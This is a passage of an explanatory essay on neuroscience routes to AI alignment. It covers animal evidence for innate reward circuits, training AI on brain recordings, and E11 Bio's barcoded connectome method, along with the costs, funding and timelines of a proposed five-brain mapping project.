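This is close to what the steering subsystem has to do in Byrnes's theory. An identifiable type of cell represents a social need, and its activity feels bad to the animal and changes the animal's behavior. The cue is fairly crude, because the mice relied on touch to tell whether they had company. In Asterisk, Marblestone also cites work from David Anderson's lab at Caltech on hypothalamic neurons that control mating by combining an animal's drive with social contact.

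However, Liu and colleagues didn't test whether a mouse attaches this feeling to learned ideas, and their groups were small, often four to eleven animals. A need for company also differs from kindness, since an AI that disliked being alone wouldn't necessarily care what happened to the people it was with.

A comparison between two mouse strains is relevant to Marblestone's plans for brain maps. FVB mice were much keener to reunite than C57 mice. After three days alone, both strains had similar numbers of isolation neurons, but the neurons were more active in FVB mice. An inherited difference in sociability can therefore show up in how strongly cells fire, and counting the cells alone would not reveal it.

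### Dopamine and birdsong

Songbirds provide evidence for another part of the theory, that the brain can compute rewards from something an animal has learned. A young male zebra finch memorizes an adult's song and then practices until he can copy it. Nobody rewards him for a good note, so *Correctness is its own reward* says he must somehow construct an internal reward function.

In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues found a signal that could do this job. While finches sang, the researchers sometimes played a sound over a chosen syllable so that the bird heard himself make a mistake. Dopamine neurons became less active after a distorted syllable and more active when the bird had reason to expect a distortion but didn't hear one.

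The team also distorted one syllable half of the time and another only a fifth of the time, as it explained in the Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017). One can write the signal as

$$\delta = q - \hat{q}$$

where $q$ is 1 for a clean syllable and 0 for a distorted one, and $\hat{q}$ is the quality the bird expects. A clean version of the often-distorted syllable gives $\delta = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, while a clean version of the other gives only $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. The neurons did respond more to the first. So the bird seems to compare each attempt with his recent performance as well as with the song he is aiming for.

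Later work showed that the dopamine signal can drive learning. Kasdin and Duffy (2025) describe experiments in which researchers activated the dopamine pathway whenever a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, and the bird began to sing it higher. Their own study followed young birds that were still learning their song. Dopamine activity was higher after attempts that sounded more like the bird's eventual adult song, according to a University of Washington summary, *Fairhall lab and Columbia University researchers join forces on groundbreaking study*.

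The signal also depends on what the bird is trying to do. In *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship* (2023), Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues measured dopamine in Area X, a region specialized for song, and in a neighboring part of the striatum that isn't connected to the song system. They compared males singing alone with males singing to a female.

| What the researchers measured (average standardized score) | Area X | Neighboring striatum |
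|---|---|---|
| Difference between clean and distorted syllables, male alone | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| Difference between clean and distorted syllables, male with female | 3.4 | No response |
| Response to a female's call while the male sang | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Response to a female's call while the male was silent | 1.9 | 1.7 |

When a female was present, the error signal in Area X fell by about half, and her calls during the male's song produced a strong response instead. Recorded calls didn't reliably have this effect. Marblestone's account in Asterisk slightly oversimplifies the findings. He says the circuits suppress error signals during courtship, but on average much of the signal remained. He also says dopamine tracks how closely a note matches the tutor's song, but these experiments used artificial distortions or compared young birds' singing with their own later singing.

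Even so, this is probably the strongest biological support for Marblestone's 2016 proposal that different brain areas receive different training signals. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* reports that fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in one midbrain area connect to the song system, and that these were the ones that signaled song errors. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* found that dopamine in Area X also peaks near the start of each stretch of song, so it doesn't only signal how well the bird sang the last note.

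The songbird recordings are weaker support for Thought Assessors because they show the result of an evaluation but not the circuit that learned to make it. Birdsong is also predictable enough that evolution could build a dedicated region to learn it, even though the particular song a finch hears varies. Feeling shame on a podcast, by contrast, needs a mechanism that works for almost any concept. Gadagkar told the Zuckerman Institute that it is still a big question whether similar systems operate in speech or in learning an instrument.

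### The fly's many teachers

Fruit flies have a brain structure that looks more like the Thought Assessors Byrnes proposes. According to Asterisk, flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, a center for learning associations. Marblestone told Patel that particular dopamine signals train particular groups of neurons to link what the fly senses to what is about to happen to it, such as getting food or getting hurt.

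It is less clear that the arrangement scales up to mammals. Langlieb and colleagues found only 13 dopamine cell types in the whole mouse brain, fewer than Marblestone's figure for the fly. If mammals have as many separate teaching signals as Byrnes suggests, most of those signals can't have their own type of dopamine neuron. They might use other chemical messengers, or dopamine neurons of the same type might carry different signals because they receive different inputs. Finding out would require a map of the connections as well as the cell atlas.

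The hand-detecting program by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman shows that a crude teaching signal can be enough for learning, at least for perception. Marblestone adds in Asterisk that an infant who can follow a caretaker's gaze can learn to attend to the same things, which helps with imitation and with understanding other minds. But the program learned only to recognize things, not to prefer some over others, such as a friendly face over an angry one.

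### Training AI on brain recordings

Some researchers skip the search for the brain's teaching signals and train AI on recordings of brain activity. They show people pictures or play them speech, record their brains, and train a network to predict the recordings from its own internal activity. They can add this to the network's ordinary training as an extra term in the cost function:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lVert y_i - W h_\theta(x_i)\right\rVert^2$$

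Here $x_i$ is a picture or sound, $y_i$ is the brain's recorded response to it, and $h_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's internal activity. The matrix $W$ translates that activity into a predicted recording, and $\lambda$ sets how much matching the brain counts relative to the ordinary task. Training then pushes the network towards representing the same information as the brain.

Zitong Lu and colleagues trained a vision model this way with EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, and the model's representations became more like those in human brains. Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva tuned pretrained speech models to predict brain blood flow, measured by fMRI, in people listening to stories. The tuned models relied less on the low-level sound of speech and improved at a range of language tasks. Marblestone told Patel that a related approach, in which his friend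 Joel Dapello put a model of the early visual cortex in front of an image-recognition network, "improves some things".

These results are about representations and provide little evidence about motives. A network trained to predict how people's brains respond to a story about cruelty may come to represent the listeners' disgust very accurately, but its training rewards accurate prediction and would reward it equally for predicting a sadist's enjoyment. The recordings also reveal little about the steering subsystem, because EEG mainly picks up activity in the cortex and ordinary fMRI has trouble separating the tiny groups of cells in the hypothalamus.

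*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) is a broader roadmap whose coauthors include Marblestone and Payne. It starts from the premise that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they cope well with unfamiliar situations and explore the world safely. The approaches it considers include training on brain data and inferring the brain's own loss functions. The second is much closer to Marblestone's main interest.

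Inferring loss functions has the same problem as the simulation test from the 2016 paper, because many different loss functions can fit the same finished circuit. A network that predicts activity in the visual cortex well might have learned from labels, from guessing missing parts of a picture, or from brain recordings, so its success wouldn't show which of these the cortex uses, if any. The songbird researchers got further because they knew what the bird was trying to copy, could make him hear a mistake, and could record the signal that followed. For a motive like wanting a friend's approval, researchers would first have to find the signal.

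## What a brain map would reveal, what it would cost and whether it would come in time

Marblestone wants to find such signals by making connectomes, maps of a brain's neurons and the synapses between them. Patel objected that researchers can already read every weight in a language model and still can't explain why it is intelligent. They know its architecture and training method from building it, not from looking at the weights. A connectome is the brain's version of the weights, so it might be just as hard to learn from.

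Marblestone replied that he wants to describe the brain by its architecture, learning rule, training data and loss function, and doesn't need to know how it represents the Golden Gate Bridge. He mentioned a paper by Kording and Tim Lillicrap about what it means to understand a neural network. A network trained to compute the digits of pi or predict stock prices may be too complicated for anyone to follow, but one can still explain how it got that way by giving those four things.

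This helps only if a connectome reveals those things, and it might reveal the rewards. A language model's loss function is in the developers' training code, so someone with only the weights would have to guess it. A brain has no separate training code, so if the steering subsystem computes rewards, it does so with cells and synapses, and a map could show which senses feed into them and where their signals go.

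The reply is weaker for the cortex, where much of the wiring comes from learning and doesn't directly show the rule that produced it. Marblestone said a connectome would still rule out many theories. For example, nobody knows whether the prefrontal cortex connects to auditory areas the same way it connects to visual ones, or how many kinds of dopamine signal there are. Labs could answer such questions one experiment at a time, but he thinks a connectome would be much faster.

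### What a static map leaves out

A connectome shows a brain's connections at a single moment. Balwit's *Barcoding Brains* cites Mineault's point that synapses turn over and that researchers can't always tell a connection's strength from its shape. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons, but turning that map into a faithful simulation has proved very hard.

Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. Researchers at the Janelia Research Campus and the University of Tübingen took the wiring of the fly's visual system from a connectome and trained the unknown parts of their model on a visual task. The model then predicted the activity of real neurons. This suggests that researchers can learn a lot from a map when they can guess what a circuit is for, though guessing is much easier for vision than for an emotion like shame.

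Marblestone's main solution is a molecularly annotated connectome, which records the type of each cell and the molecules at its synapses as well as the wiring. He concedes that this wouldn't give the strength of each synapse or allow a simulation. He suggests also recording activity in some brains and training a model to predict that activity from the brain's structure. The molecules matter especially in the hypothalamus, because neuropeptides can carry signals between neurons that no synapse connects.

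Another approach is to watch connections change. Convergent Research's *Meridial* describes a new organization, set up in London in 2026 with support from the British funding agency ARIA, that plans to repeatedly map the same living circuits at the level of synapses. Repeated maps could provide evidence about learning rules that no map of a dead brain can. But Meridial aims to improve drugs for brain disorders and has no stated plan to look for reward signals.

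### Why a focused research organization

Marblestone and Payne think universities and companies are both badly suited to mapping whole brains. A university lab can't put dozens of engineers on one five-year goal, because its researchers have to worry about tenure and the next grant. A company could hire the engineers, but it would struggle to profit from a map that anyone can download.

Their solution is a focused research organization (FRO), a non-profit start-up with a full-time team that is set up to run for a limited time. It builds one tool or dataset for public use, then shuts down or finds another source of support. Convergent Research pioneered the model, and its FRO for connectomics is E11 Bio, which Payne runs.

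Marblestone and Payne go too far in calling a dedicated organization "the only realistic path forward", because others already do some of the work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has a program called BRAIN CONNECTS, for which NINDS, one of its institutes, lists 11 grants, including some for electron-microscope pipelines to map whole mouse brains. Zetta AI, a company founded by a former Princeton graduate student, aligns brain images and traces neurons for research groups, according to Princeton University (2025). A focused research organization (FRO) may still be the best way to finish and publish a map of a whole brain.

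Patel also asked whether the Human Genome Project had been a mistake, since the money could have gone into making sequencing cheaper. Marblestone said the first genome cost about $3 billion, or a dollar per letter. The price then fell about a million-fold in ten years, because the US genome institute got companies to compete to lower it and the companies learned to read millions of DNA fragments in parallel. He expects something similar in connectomics, which is why E11 began by developing technology. Sequencing is only one precedent, though, and it may have been unusually easy to make cheaper.

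### How E11's method works

The standard method is to cut brain tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and use software to follow each neuron from one slice to the next. This has produced complete maps of fruit fly brains. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* describes one that also covers the nerve cord. In mice, researchers have so far mapped a cubic millimeter of visual cortex with about half a billion connections. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger.

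The main difficulty is correcting the software's mistakes, because it often splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that fully tracing about 1,500 neurons in the cubic millimeter took more than a million manual fixes. That is roughly 700 per neuron, and at the same rate the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would need almost 50 billion.

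E11's method, PRISM, makes neighboring neurons easier to tell apart:

1. Researchers inject a mouse's brain with harmless viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 protein tags. Several viruses infect each neuron at random, so it fills with its own combination of tags, called a barcode.
2. They slice the tissue, embed it in a gel similar to the one in diapers, and make it swell to five times its original width. A light microscope can then see details that would normally require an electron microscope.
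3. They stain the tissue with antibodies that make particular proteins glow, photograph it, wash the antibodies off and start again. Seven rounds cover all 18 tags and five proteins found at synapses.
4. Software uses the barcodes to find the boundaries between neurons. It then rejoins fragments with matching barcodes, even across gaps where tissue is missing.

Eighteen tags allow $2^{18} - 1 = 262{,}143$ barcodes. Payne and colleagues estimated that about 100,000 occurred in the brain they studied, and 80% of the cells they checked had a unique barcode. In a whole mouse brain, about 700 neurons would share each of 100,000 barcodes. This sharing is less of a problem because the software compares only fragments that are fairly close together. But some neurons run right across the brain, and E11 plans to make many more barcodes.

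In the October 2025 results, the software could follow a neuron about eight times as far before making an error as it could with single-color light-microscope images. The team also detected some 9 million synapses. These are good results for a pilot, but they don't show that PRISM traces neurons better than electron microscopy, and they cover only neurons that had taken up the tags.

The sample was also tiny, at 0.01 cubic millimeters of mouse hippocampus. A whole mouse brain has 50,000 times that volume. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) aimed to increase the volume about ten-fold each year and map a whole mouse brain within five years. Five ten-fold increases would be enough, since $\log_{10} 50{,}000 \approx 4.7$, but E11 would have to keep up that pace every year. In November 2026, E11 Bio's *Careers* page advertised jobs scaling up its imaging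 and managing petabytes of data.

### Five brains for $150 million

In August 2025 Marblestone and Payne proposed a new FRO, the Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative. They asked Congress to give the National Science Foundation (NSF) an extra $30 million a year for five years. Of that $150 million, $50 million would buy microscopes, robots and data storage, and $100 million would cover running costs.

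The project would map five brains:

- A male and a female laboratory mouse.
- A prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs.
- A tree shrew, which is very territorial and more closely related to primates.
- A naked mole-rat, which lives in highly cooperative colonies.

Circuits common to all of them might be basic to mammals, while differences might help explain why voles bond and tree shrews fight over territory. But the plan includes only one brain of each species. If the vole's hypothalamus differs from the mouse's, researchers won't know whether the difference comes from the species or from that particular vole, and the species also differ in diet, habitat and much else. Payne's own roadmap calls for many comparisons between connectomes, and says connectomes must become routine and affordable to make this possible.

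| Year | What the project would deliver |
|---|---|
| 1 | Working microscopes and a pilot map of about 10 cubic millimeters |
| 2 | A complete male mouse connectome, with cell types and major neurotransmitters |
| 3 | Labels for the reward circuits, and an online viewer for AI labs |
| 4 | The vole, tree shrew and mole-rat, and a public hackathon to search for steering circuits |
| 5 | Final datasets, and a facility open to outside users |

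The schedule is extremely fast. The pilot in the first year would be 1,000 times larger than E11's 2025 sample, and the mouse brain in the second year would be 50 times larger than the pilot. The schedule doesn't give a date for the female mouse.

Dividing $150 million by five gives $30 million per brain. Almost everyone who estimates the cost of mapping a mouse brain starts from a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. Payne summarizes its figures for electron microscopy as $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning the images and tracing neurons, and $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading. The total is roughly $8 billion to $22 billion.

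Even if barcodes eliminated human proofreading, the other $1.1 billion would remain. Payne expects light microscopes to cut the cost of imaging to a tenth, and better software to make tracing 10 to 100 times cheaper. Applying those reductions to the Wellcome figures gives

$$\frac{300}{10} + \frac{800}{100} = 38 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{300}{10} + \frac{800}{10} = 110$$

in millions of dollars. So E11's target of $100 million for a first mouse, which Balwit reports, is consistent with its own assumptions. An average of $30 million is below even the optimistic end of the range, although later brains should be cheaper because they can use the same equipment. Data storage could also cause trouble. Payne says that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so the project would have to compress them as they came off the microscopes.

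| Map | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly brain, about 140,000 neurons | More than $40 million | Finished in 2024 |
| Mouse brain by electron microscopy | About $8 billion to $22 billion | Projected from the Wellcome report |
| First mouse brain with E11's method | $100 million | E11's target |
| Average brain in the 2025 proposal | $30 million | Proposed |
| Later mouse brains with equipment already paid for | $10 million to tens of millions | Projected |
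| Human brain at the proposal's average cost | $30 billion | Simple extrapolation |

Only the fly's cost comes from a completed map. That map cost about $290 per neuron, while a $30 million mouse map would cost 43 cents per neuron. Marblestone has been optimistic about cost since at least 2019. Payne traces the estimate of tens of millions of dollars for later brains to an essay Marblestone wrote that year.

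The last row uses Marblestone's estimate that a human brain is about 1,000 times larger than a mouse's. He doubts that anyone needs to map every neuron and would settle for the human steering subsystem, which is less than a tenth of the brain and would cost up to $3 billion at the same rate. The $150 million proposal doesn't include this human map. The omission matters for alignment because Byrnes suspects that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. A mouse or vole map might show how a brain attaches rewards to learned ideas without showing which rewards make people kind.

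### Who has paid so far

There seems to be no public sign that anyone has funded the five-brain proposal, and nobody appears to have finished a whole mouse connectome. When Patel asked in December 2025 where the money would come from, Marblestone said this was "very TBD". Philanthropists had paid for E11 until then. He had tried to interest AI labs seven or eight years earlier, with little success.

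He was more hopeful about Tech Labs, a program for teams outside traditional universities that NSF announced on December 12, 2025, according to The Scientist. He thought a Tech Lab could work with E11 to map the mouse brain, using government and philanthropic money. NSF has since invited proposals for what it calls X-Labs, apparently a development of the same idea. One of the first two topics was instruments for sensing and imaging, which could include connectomics, but inviting proposals does not commit NSF to funding a mouse brain map.

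Private investment has been small. Eon Systems, which wants to emulate whole brains on computers, raised a seed round of $3.5 million, according to its investor Untapped Ventures. Some experts in the field also have other priorities. Davi Bock, whose lab took the 21 million images behind the 2024 fly connectome, now leads a $19 million effort described in The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). He plans to use electron microscopy for many smaller projects that other researchers request, instead of another giant map.

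### Would the maps come in time?

Marblestone admits that his research isn't very relevant in a scenario like *AI 2027*, a forecast of extremely rapid AI progress. His own timeline for transformative AI is about ten years, or around 2035 counting from December 2025. He told Patel that getting useful connectomes by then would take "a really big push", with funding in the low billions of dollars for the wider program.

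If the five-brain project starts in January 2027 and keeps to its schedule, the first mouse brain map would be ready at the end of 2028 and all five at the end of 2031. On Marblestone's timeline, researchers would then have about four years to work out what the circuits do, design a reward function from them and test it in an AI, which is tight but possible.

Some well-informed people expect AGI much sooner. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). On that timeline, it would arrive before the first mouse connectome. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026).

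The Forecasting Research Institute got very different answers for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) said 2047. Either date would leave plenty of time for brain maps. But this milestone is harder than Legg's, and the panel answered in April and May, months before Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

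Faster AI progress could also speed up brain mapping, since proofreading is the largest cost and better software might do most of it. Imaging is harder to speed up. Balwit reports that imaging one mouse brain in five years would take about 20 electron microscopes running around the clock.

Funding the maps is therefore best seen as a bet that AI will progress slowly enough for the maps to help. Marblestone argues that even a few billion dollars is small next to the trillions going into AI chips, and that the maps would be useful for studying conditions such as autism and schizophrenia whatever happens with AI. That makes the project reasonable to fund, but the hope that it will succeed is not a good reason to delay other alignment work.

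### Could the maps speed up AI?

If a connectome showed how the brain learns, AI developers could use that to build more capable systems, even if no one knew how to make them kind. Byrnes takes this risk seriously and wants researchers to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem well before they understand the cortex. Otherwise developers might know how to build brain-like AGI but not how to make it compassionate, even if they wanted to.

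He still thinks better connectomics would do more good than harm. A map of the cortex would mostly record what an animal has learned, and neuroscientists have already written a great deal about how the cortex is organized. Researchers have traced few of the specialized circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, except those that matter for well-studied problems such as obesity, so a cheap map would add much more there.

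The opposing case concerns whole-brain emulation, which means running a copy of a particular brain on a computer. A faithful emulation of a person might be safer than other forms of AGI because it would start with human motives. But researchers would have to understand many parts of the brain before they could copy all of it, and AI developers could use the findings about each part right away. Partial success is much more likely than complete success, so the research could do harm for years without ever helping. Using machine learning to fill gaps in an emulation makes this worse, since the result may be more capable without being more human.

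This argument is weaker against connectomics alone, and people who accept it can consistently support brain maps that don't reveal learning algorithms. But Marblestone hopes the maps will reveal them. He told Patel that connectomes would help to settle whether the cortex uses something like backpropagation, and Payne promises in the roadmap blueprints for AI that learns continually and uses less energy. Byrnes thinks continual learning is the ability that language models lack. If Marblestone and Payne are right about what the maps can do, Byrnes's reassurance is weaker than it looks.

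The proposed remedies for static maps add to the problem, because recording the molecules at synapses and watching the synapses change would make a connectome more informative about how the cortex learns as well as about rewards. Mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex would be one way to reduce the risk, and it would also be cheaper. The 2025 proposal instead calls for publishing a whole mouse brain in the second year and labeling its reward circuits in the third.
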